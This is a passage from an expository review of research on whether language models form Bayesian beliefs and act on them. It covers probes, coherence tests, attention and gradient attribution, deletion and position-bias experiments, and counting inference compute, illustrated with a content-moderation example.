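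Another check needs no likelihoods. A Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction, so the probabilities it would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely that observation is, must average to its prior. In the moderation example, a fifth of all posts contain the phrase. The probability that a post is hateful is 0.6 with the phrase and 0.1 without it, and the weighted average is 0.2, which is the prior. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, applied this rule to medical diagnoses by GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for the probability of a condition, then for its probability given each possible value of a further fact about the patient. The language models' averages typically missed the first probability by much more than those of a statistical model fitted to the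 true frequencies, and none of the language models was consistently the best. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found similar evidence in controlled experiments, where models' predictions drifted in ways that a Bayesian's could not.

### Finding out what a model believes

All these tests depend on how the researcher measures belief. The simplest way is to ask the model for a number. Researchers with access to the network's output can read the probabilities of the possible answers, as Imran and colleagues did. If they have access to its internal activations, they can train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a quantity from those activations.

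These measures can differ for good reasons, because a token probability can reflect the model's choice of answer rather than its belief. A model that believes a post is hateful with 60% probability may put 99% of its probability on the word "hateful" because that is the better of the two permitted answers.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probes with models' stated beliefs in three games. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played a version of poker, repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word. Probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden quantities, such as an opponent's card. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train a probe in the same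 way.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model believes what the probe predicts. Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes on games with known answers, so the probes may have learned to do some of the inference. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history of the game. It predicted the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, almost as well as the probe did. But it stayed near chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent was. The probe did better on that task, so the network must have done part of that inference itself.

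Both kinds of belief became less Bayesian as the games went on. The coherence coefficient for the probed beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games. In Llama 3.1, updates were about the right size in early rounds and too small later. Sobotka and colleagues could test GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through their stated beliefs, which also became less Bayesian, but more slowly.

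Inferring a prior from repeated answers is riskier still. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, examined a method that psychologists use on people. For example, the experimenter reports three heads in ten tosses of a coin and asks how many heads to expect in 100. The experimenter then uses the answer as the coin's bias to simulate ten new tosses, and asks again using the new result. If each answer is a random draw from the respondent's posterior, the distribution of biases eventually matches the respondent's prior. In an earlier study, this method suggested that language models expect coins to land always heads or always tails.

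Cui and Yu showed that a model with no such belief could produce the same result. Suppose the model always scales up what it saw, so it answers 30 after three heads in ten. The simulated tosses still vary, so the count keeps changing until it reaches zero or ten, and then stays there. Since no step changes the expected count, a chain that starts at three heads ends at ten 30% of the time and at zero 70% of the time. The experimenter would report a prior concentrated on extreme coins, even though the model had only repeated the observed frequency.

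Their remedy is to vary the starting count, since a true prior should not depend on it. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o mini's results followed the starting count almost exactly as the formula predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's centred on fair coins wherever the chain began. The remedy failed for GPT-4o, whose chains always ended near all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. This looked like a stable prior but was not one. These models are from 2024, but the problem applies to any model that gives nearly the same answer every time. A model that labels a post hateful in all of 100 calls may still assign a probability only slightly above 50% to the post being hateful.

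Asking for a number avoids this problem, but the number can change from one call to the next. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and its opponent 50%, with no draw possible, would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. When the researchers asked related questions about future events in separate chats, most combinations of model and rule produced Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios. Within one chat, where a model could see its earlier answers and make the next one fit them, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The result for separate chats is the relevant one because experiments on choices normally put each post in its own call, although random variation between calls can by itself stop probabilities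 from adding up.

Reasoning adds to the variation in the probabilities a model states. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. Averaging many separately stated probabilities therefore estimates what a model tends to believe about a post, but it may miss the belief that led to a particular label.

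### Acting on the belief

If a model's stated probability contains all the information that guided its decision, knowing the decision should not help predict the truth any further. For example, among patients to whom the model gave a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnosed should be no more likely to have it than the others. Yamin and colleagues tested this condition for their four model settings in four medical domains, without assuming any utilities. Their formal test rejected it in all 16 cases, so the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities.

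Adding the decision to the stated probability often reduced the error in predicting the true condition only slightly. The average reduction was 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other three settings. The reduction was statistically clear in eight of the 16 cases. Some of this reduction could appear even in a model that always acts on its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate calls, so if the stated number is a noisy reading of the belief, the decision will supply some of the information that the noise removed.

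They also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine cases and were consistent with a weaker version of the condition in six. Only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about feverish children clearly violated it. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would show only that some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs could have made the same decisions. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

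Smolin and Wilder's main experiment handles the noise by treating every response as an imperfect reading of one hidden number. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers inferred the hidden number from the answers to one group of questions and used it to predict the answers to the other group.

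For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. In weak models, such as Gemma 3 4B, the answers were much less related to each other, and the stated probability summarized them poorly.

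The experiment also tested expected utility directly, with three versions of the same decision. In one, the model was told to act if the probability exceeded one third. In another, it was told that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the last, it was offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. An agent that maximises expected points should act when the probability exceeds one third in all three versions. Smolin and Wilder repeated this with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, these differences largely disappeared, and the actual thresholds came closest to the instructed ones.

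This is the best evidence that a recent model can act on its beliefs as the theory requires, whereas the small open models described earlier mostly ignored the stated penalties. But all the thresholds were a third or lower, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models become suitably cautious when false alarms carry a larger penalty than misses. It also didn't test updating, and a model that was consistently far too confident could have done just as well.

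Models sometimes ignore penalties because they fail to act on their beliefs, not because the beliefs are wrong. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty for errors rose to 100, so the rising stakes had not distorted their judgement of their own knowledge. But they kept answering regardless of that judgement, and on very hard questions they scored worse than if they had never answered.

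Sobotka and colleagues measured such losses in their two-action games by comparing each model's play with the best reply to its own probed belief. The best reply earned more in about 95% of games, but this includes games in which a model chose the right action with 99% probability and lost a tiny amount through the other 1%. Average payoffs better show the size of the losses. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and replying to its probed belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The probe for the opponent's strategy captured little more than a count of past moves, so the shortfall may reflect a failure to use the history rather than to act on a belief. But the models also did worse than the best reply to the beliefs they stated.

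One trivial cause was the label on the action. Llama 3.1 often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". In a labelling task, this bias would look like a difference in utility between two kinds of error. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly avoided it. GPT-5.4 mini, answering without reasoning, could have earned more by following its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

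Expected utility also requires consistent preferences. If a model prefers outcome A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, or no utility function can describe its choices. Imran and colleagues report that Mazeika and colleagues found fewer violations of this rule in larger models. Preferences should also stay stable when a question is repeated. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves across repetitions, whereas models with narrow additional training often did. A consistent ranking doesn't show how a model weighs an uncertain gain against a sure one. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models with such rankings also didn't write better texts for the outcomes they ranked higher.

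### Inside a model trained to imitate a Bayesian

Choices and stated probabilities can't show whether a network computes a belief and then uses it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for both steps, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user wanted. It has to infer the user's hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time.

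The researchers compared two versions of the model from earlier work. One was trained to copy the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, and the other was trained on the flights users chose, including choices that nobody could have predicted from the evidence up to that point. The untrained model performed close to chance.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian program | Trained on users' choices |
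|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian program | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement if the program acts on the model's probed beliefs | 86% | 78% |
| Correct responses to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Correct responses to a belief taken from the other model | 61% | 61% |

The first row compares recommendations, where guessing would score 33%. Even the Bayesian-trained model's errors were fairly sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%.

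For the second row, the exact program chose a flight using the beliefs about the user that probes read from each model. This hardly improved on the Bayesian-trained model's own choices, which suggests that its remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs. The other model would have gained nine percentage points, so it contained useful information that its choices didn't reflect.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the beliefs. They averaged the internal activations from cases with a strong known preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended the result into the activations for a new case. The model responded correctly if it changed its recommendation when the new belief required it and kept it otherwise. Guessing would be correct about half the time. The Bayesian-trained model responded correctly in 77% of cases, while random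 changes of the same size had almost no effect. The other model was near chance, and beliefs taken from the Bayesian-trained model raised it only to 61%, so training had affected both the beliefs and how the model used them.

The intervention worked only when the researchers changed eight layers and dozens of text positions at once, so the belief isn't stored in one place. Nobody yet knows how the network turns it into a recommendation. Training on the Bayesian program also worked better than training on users' choices in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but all three models are small and older, with narrow training on one task. Narrow training left the models in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* prone to contradicting themselves, so a general-purpose model may not work the same way inside.

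### Approximately Bayesian, or Bayesian on request

One reading of these results is that language models are approximately Bayesian and getting better. Coherence rose with size in the older models that Imran and colleagues tested, and one hidden number predicted most of what the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study did. The sceptical reading is that models can produce Bayes-like answers when a task calls for them but have no stable belief behind their choices. The best evidence for this is that answers to related questions become inconsistent when each is asked in a separate chat, and that updates weaken over long games even in GPT-5.

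The evidence favours the optimistic reading for strong models that reason before answering and face explicit probabilities or payoffs, but it favours the sceptics for small models and for models that must answer at once. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, since Filbry and colleagues greatly improved the same models just by letting them reason. Variation between calls doesn't rule out beliefs altogether, because Smolin and Wilder could usually predict a model's decisions from what it had stated after a different piece of reasoning, though less well. The evidence doesn't support general claims such as Jain and Krishnamurthy's that language-model agents are Bayesian utility maximisers.

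A researcher who wants to estimate a model's cost of information can test whether that model updates and acts as a Bayesian. Before showing it any real posts, the researcher can describe the phrase from the moderation example, with its frequencies of 60% and 10% and the prior of one in five. The researcher can then ask for the probability in some calls and for a decision under various penalties in others. If the model states about 0.6 and switches from passing to flagging when the threshold drops below 0.6, its errors on real posts more likely come from what it extracts from the text. If it fails this test, a λ computed from its labels will mix the cost of reading with mistakes in arithmetic and judgement.

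## Finding which parts of the input a model uses

λ summarises how closely a model's answers follow the truth, but not which passages they depend on. Suppose the platform shows the model each post together with the comment it replies to, and either text alone is enough to label 80% of posts correctly. A model that used only the post and a model that used only the comment could have the same accuracy and the same λ, yet they would fail on different posts. To tell them apart, a researcher can examine the network as it processes the text, or change the text and see whether the answer changes.

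### Reading the attention weights

The quickest method is to record the attention weights from the position where the model answers to every earlier position. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 weights for every pair of positions. Researchers often average them. The method requires access to the network's internals, which commercial services don't normally provide.

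Attention weights partly reflect position rather than content. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes how tokens at the beginning and end of a prompt receive extra weight whatever they mean, and how the first few tokens act as "attention sinks" that absorb surplus weight. Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, explain that a head's weights must sum to one even when no position is relevant to it, so the sinks receive the weight by default. Averaging attention weights can therefore rank the opening words of a prompt highly even if they have no effect on the answer.

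Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) recount the early findings in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Jain and Wallace reported that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that large changes to the weights often had little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. According to Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results did not fully rule out an explanatory role for attention. Most of these studies used classifiers rather than models that generate text.

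Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied this question in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, two small models that answered questions about a supplied text. They measured the influence of each part of the text by deleting parts at random and recording how the probability of the model's original answer changed. For Phi-3.5-mini, average attention predicted these changes poorly. But when they learned a separate coefficient for each attention head, the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted the effects of deletion about as well as a method that ran many deletions on every new text. Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, analysing a new text took less than half as long as one run.

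A good predictor isn't necessarily a cause, so Dangal and Shakya tested causation by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which earlier work had suggested help models retain context. The weights on these tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions didn't reliably improve. The change had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA-3.2 models, seemed to harm the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, whereas predictions failed to improve at distances of 40 to 90. The bonus also went to grammatical words rather than to words that contained an answer, so the experiment doesn't rule out that shifting attention to a relevant fact would help.

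The newer evidence therefore supports using attention weights to predict, with little compute, the effect of deleting a passage, if the researcher has calibrated the weights on the same model. Without calibration, a large average weight is weak evidence that a model used a passage.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the probability of an answer changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. The researcher runs the text through the model, computes the gradients in one backward pass, and adds up their absolute values for each passage. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes two refinements. One multiplies the gradient by the token's representation. The other, gradient Shapley, combines gradients from several points between a baseline input and the real text. All three methods require access to the model's weights.

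Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if a passage were absent. Gradient methods typically err because of this difference. For example, if a slur already drives the part of the network that detects slurs to its maximum, weakening the word slightly would make no difference, so its gradient would be near zero even though deleting it might reverse the label.

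In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared attention and gradients as ways to rank tokens by importance in Llama-3.1-8B. For each ranking, they measured the probability of the correct next token twice, first with the highest-ranked tokens blanked out and then with all the other tokens blanked out. The score is the second probability minus the first, over a range of cut-offs, so a higher score means a better ranking.

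| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, did far better than plain gradients on reading comprehension. Average attention did better still and nearly matched the researchers' own method, which traces the answer backwards through the network. Average attention captured much less when the task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, probably because the answer to a comprehension question is in a few words that the model can copy, while the evidence for a sentiment is spread across the review. Moderation is more like judging sentiment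 than answering comprehension questions.

Plain gradients can still identify tokens that decide a model's output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 real mistakes by language models, and masking the tokens with the largest gradients removed the wrong output in 58 of them. However, the gradients spread importance over more tokens than another method did.

### Is self-attention a form of rational inattention?

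Jain and Krishnamurthy's analogy between self-attention and rational inattention has some mathematical basis. A head gives each position $j$ a score $s_j$, which measures how well a "query" vector from the current position matches a "key" vector from position $j$. The softmax formula then turns the scores into weights. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that these weights solve an optimisation problem. Among all weights $p_j$ that sum to one, they maximise

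$$\sum_j p_j s_j+\tau H(p),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}.$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the weights in nats, and τ sets how much the entropy counts. If τ is 1 and four positions have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.71 and the others 0.10 each. The average score is 1.42 and the entropy is 0.92, for a total of 2.34. Putting all the weight on the first position would give a total of 2, and equal weights would give 1.89.

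Maximising entropy is the same as staying close to equal weights. Litman and Guo replace the equal weights with an arbitrary default $\pi_j$, and the solution becomes

$$p_j=\frac{\pi_j e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k \pi_k e^{s_k/\tau}}.$$

This has the same form as Matějka and McKay's choice rule, with the default in place of the overall choice frequencies, the score in place of utility, and τ in place of λ.

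But a rationally inattentive agent chooses its default, whereas standard attention has a fixed, uniform one. If the four scores never changed from one input to the next, the agent would need no information to pick the first position, so it would always pick it. Softmax would still put 29% of the weight on the other positions. Litman and Guo's modified transformer learns its default in training, but the theory requires the default to equal the average weights, and nothing ensures that a learned default does.

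The score isn't a payoff either, since a head that tracks commas gives commas high scores whether missing a hateful post loses one point or nine. The designers set τ according to the length of the vectors, and a low weight saves no computation. The entropy term penalises concentrated weights, not information about the state. A head that puts all its weight on an attention sink has the lowest possible entropy, and so the largest penalty, but may pass on nothing about the post.

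Any softmax solves a problem of this kind, including the one used to sample the next token. The resemblance alone therefore doesn't establish rational inattention, because random sampling would then count as rational inattention too.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also argue that a language model optimises its attention to select the tokens that best predict the next one, because pretraining minimises an entropic loss. Training does shape the attention weights, but the usual loss penalises only wrong predictions, not the information used, and the network can't repeat this optimisation when a prompt changes the payoffs. Their other argument is that a larger model or a longer context window improves accuracy at a higher cost, but the user makes that trade-off rather than the model.

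### Deleting a passage

Deleting a sentence from the input measures its influence more directly. The researcher removes the sentence, runs the model again and checks how much the probability of the original answer changes. This works even if the model returns only answers, but the researcher must then call it many times to estimate the probability. With an open model, the researcher can instead block attention to the sentence in every layer, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, and leave the rest of the prompt in place.

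Deleting one passage at a time fails when passages duplicate each other. Suppose a model flags a post with probability 0.95 if it contains at least one of two slurs and 0.10 if it contains neither. If the post contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Deleting each slur at random with probability one half solves the problem. When the first slur is present, the model flags the post 95% of the time. When it is absent, the average is 52.5%, because the second slur is also missing half the time. The estimated effect of each slur is therefore 42.5 percentage points. This method requires more runs, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 per text.

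The shortened text may also differ from the model's training data. Madsen and colleagues warn that common replacements, such as random tokens or blanks, produce inputs unlike anything in training, so the answer may change because the input is unusual rather than because the evidence is missing. They trained a model, Steerling-8B, on texts with masked tokens so that inputs with gaps would resemble its training data. For an existing model, a simple control is to delete an irrelevant passage of the same length and measure how much the answer changes.

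These problems also affect studies that use deletion to judge other methods, including the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B above. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can score better merely because its altered input keeps more information.

### Altering a passage

Changing what a passage says keeps the prompt natural and about the same length. Suppose a prompt reports that two equally reliable moderators independently judged a post hateful. Asked whether the post is hateful, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.90. Reversing only the first moderator's verdict lowers that probability to 0.30, while reversing only the second's lowers it to 0.85.

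Log-odds are the right scale for comparing these changes, because independent pieces of evidence add up on it:

| Version of the prompt | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts "hateful" | 0.90 | 2.20 | – |
| First verdict reversed | 0.30 | −0.85 | 3.04 |
| Second verdict reversed | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.46 |

A Bayesian's belief would shift equally whichever verdict was reversed. If posts were equally likely to be hateful or acceptable beforehand, and the two verdicts together justified a probability of 0.90, reversing either one would lower it to 0.50, because the verdicts would cancel out. The model instead gave the first verdict 6.6 times the weight of the second.

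Reversing a verdict removes evidence for "yes" and adds equal evidence for "no", so each verdict contributes half of the shift caused by reversing it. The first verdict contributes 1.52 and the second 0.23, and the remaining 0.44 is a general leaning towards "yes". If the contributions add up, reversing both verdicts should lower the probability to 0.21. A very different result would mean that the model treats disagreement between the moderators as evidence in itself.

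If the researcher estimates the probabilities by counting answers, reliably distinguishing 0.90 from 0.85 takes about 680 independent answers per version. As with the coin-tossing chains, the frequency of "yes" can also differ from the model's belief, so it is safer to ask the model for a probability. The new wording must be as clear and forceful as the old, or the test will measure the difference in wording.

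### Unread or discounted

The small shift for the second verdict reflects inattention only if little information about that verdict reached the answer. The model may instead have processed the verdict and given it little weight. That would be a mistake in updating, or a reasonable response if the model inferred that the second moderator copied the first.

A researcher can tell them apart by removing the first verdict and reversing the second again. If the answer now changes sharply, the model can read the second verdict and was discounting it when the first was present. If the answer still barely changes, the researcher can add to the instructions that the second moderator is right 99% of the time. This should increase the verdict's effect if the model reads it but treats it as unreliable, but can't if the model never processes it. The researcher can also put the second verdict first. If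 the model still gives more weight to whichever verdict comes first, the neglect comes from the layout of the prompt.

Asking the model what the second moderator decided is less useful, because the prompt is still available and the model can retrieve the verdict for the first time when the question arrives. A person who answers correctly after the text is taken away must have read it earlier. The model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either, because, as Madsen and colleagues note, it may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

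With an open model, the researcher can train a probe to predict the second verdict from the activations at the position where the model answers. If the probe succeeds, information about the verdict reached that position, although the model may still have given it little weight. Editing the activations, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, can then show whether the answer depends on them.

Averaging over calls can make a model that doesn't use a verdict in most calls look like one that discounts it in every call. Suppose the model uses the second verdict in only one call out of eight and then weights it as a Bayesian would. Reversing that verdict lowers the probability to 0.50 in those calls and leaves it at 0.90 in the others, for an average of 0.85. If the model states a probability in each call, the individual answers will cluster around 0.50 and 0.90 rather than around 0.85.

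### Moving a fact

To test whether a model neglects part of a prompt, the researcher puts the same fact at the beginning, middle and end and compares accuracy. The test needs only the model's answers. The main difficulty is that moving a fact also changes the text around it and its distance from the question. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) adds that task difficulty and text length also affect the result, so the pattern from one task may not hold for another.

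Liu and colleagues (2023) found that language models answered best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle". This effect has become small in large recent models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and tried that document in five positions with 500 questions per language. In English, accuracy in the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With 500 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. In Arabic, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 rose to 6.2 points.

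The order of the answer options can matter more than the order of the documents. When Li and colleagues moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question between A and D, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese, even with a prompt to think step by step. The order barely affected models with a built-in reasoning mode. A moderation study should therefore alternate which label comes first.

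*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why models use the middle of a text less. In this analysis, the structure of a deep transformer favours the beginning and end before any training, and the first 100 training steps increase the imbalance. The small gaps in recent models suggest that full training can largely correct this.

Some models still have difficulty with longer prompts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem among other problems with worked solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they moved the problem from the end of the prompt to the middle.

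| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Each figure is based on 50 problems per position, so changes of a few points could be chance, but the large drops at 64,000 tokens are far too large to be. The surrounding text mattered as much as the length. When the other problems had no solutions, all four newer models (MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) scored 16 to 56 points lower on problems in the middle.

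These drops are consistent with the small gaps that Li and colleagues found. Their test kept the question at the end and moved only the document with the answer. Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself, so a model also had to work out which of many problems to solve. The models apparently often solved the wrong one. In the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers matched the solution to a surrounding problem when the question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the question at the end, its best position, brought all nine models within four points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens.

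An estimate of λ from short prompts with the post at the end may not hold when the post is in the middle of a long conversation. Researchers need to be as careful with the instructions as with the post, because a model may fail to account for the penalty for a miss or apply the wrong rule.

### Noticing what is missing

Sometimes the evidence is an omission, as when a post quotes someone but leaves out the sentence that changes the meaning. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify omissions in *AbsenceBench*, which uses poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They removed about a tenth of the lines from each document, showed the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked for the missing lines. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share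 of its listed lines that are missing.

The best of 14 models at finding deletions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. On code changes, no model scored more than 40%. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and all three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average for finding deletions.

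Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has difficulty with gaps because a deleted line leaves no key for a query to match. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. But placeholders also make the task easier for any reader by showing where to look and how many lines to list. The deleted line also still appears in the original version, where a model can attend to it. The model then has to check whether each line has a counterpart in the other version. Errors in keeping track of these checks could therefore explain the failures just as well as difficulty attending to gaps. Reasoning raised the scores of the two models tested with and without it by only 7.9%, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per document.

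These scores describe models from the first half of 2025. AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists the same models at the top, so it doesn't show how well current models do. But the results show how an inferred cost could mislead. All the evidence was in the prompt, and the models found insertions in similar documents almost perfectly. A researcher who computed λ from the deletion task alone would assign these models a high cost of reading, even though their difficulty was with comparing two texts.

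## Comparing inferred costs with computation that can be counted

A cost inferred from a model's answers is measured in points, while the provider's bill is in tokens and dollars. If the inferred cost reflects a real resource, it and the bill should rise and fall together when the payoffs change. To check this, a researcher must first know which parts of the bill can change while the model judges the same post.

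### What each token costs

In one forward pass, a transformer processes one token through all its layers. Each parameter multiplies a number and adds the product to a running total, so the pass takes about two operations per parameter. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only these "active" parameters count. Attention adds a term that grows with the context, because the network compares the current position with every earlier one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a token with *n* tokens before it takes roughly

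$$16\text{ billion}+524{,}000\times n$$

operations. After 1,000 tokens of context, the second term adds only 3%. After 30,000, it doubles the total.

Reading a 300-token prompt takes about 4.8 trillion operations, no matter how hard the post in it is to judge. Writing 2,000 reasoning tokens before the label adds 33 trillion.

Token counts can be a misleading measure of computation when models differ in size. *OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and an accuracy of 21.5%, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and 67.5%. The larger model has 17 billion active parameters, so it needed about 0.9 quadrillion operations per problem, against 2.1 quadrillion for the smaller one, excluding the attention term. The smaller model used 4.4 times as many tokens but only 2.3 times as many operations.

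The formula fails for some designs. An early-exit model stops at an intermediate layer once its prediction seems certain enough, so easy tokens take less computation. Some experimental transformers run the same layers repeatedly and set the number of repetitions themselves. A commercial service may also contain more than one model. *Exstill* (2026) describes how GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on the request's complexity. With an ordinary transformer, though, the amount of computation can respond to the payoffs almost only through the amount of text the model writes.

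### The layer at which a prediction settles

Some researchers estimate effort inside the forward pass by counting the layers before the prediction settles. They usually use the logit lens, which takes the step that turns the last layer's output into word probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. The result approximates what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used this to define a "deep-thinking ratio". For each generated token, they compute a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every layer and measure its distance from the final layer's distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The token's settling depth is the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less. Tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers are called deep-thinking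 tokens, and the ratio is their share of all tokens in the answer. In a 36-layer model, tokens that settle at layer 31 or later count, so an answer with 60 of them among 400 tokens has a ratio of 0.15. In one sample answer, words such as "and" settled early, while the numbers after an equals sign settled late.

To validate the ratio, Chen and colleagues compared it with accuracy. They sampled 25 answers per question from eight versions of reasoning models on four mathematics and science tests, sorted the answers into five groups by their ratio, and computed the accuracy of each group. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.69 with the ratio and −0.59 with the number of tokens.

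Each of these correlations rests on only five points, and the groups mix answers to easy and hard questions, so longer answers may be answers to harder questions. Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers to each question and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. With gpt-oss-120b, this raised accuracy on a 30-question mathematics contest from 92.7% to 94.7%, a gain of less than one question, and roughly halved the number of tokens. But they computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, and using the whole answer did no better (94.0%). Since a model does little of the work on a contest problem in its first 50 tokens, the ratio may reflect how an answer starts rather than how much effort goes into it.

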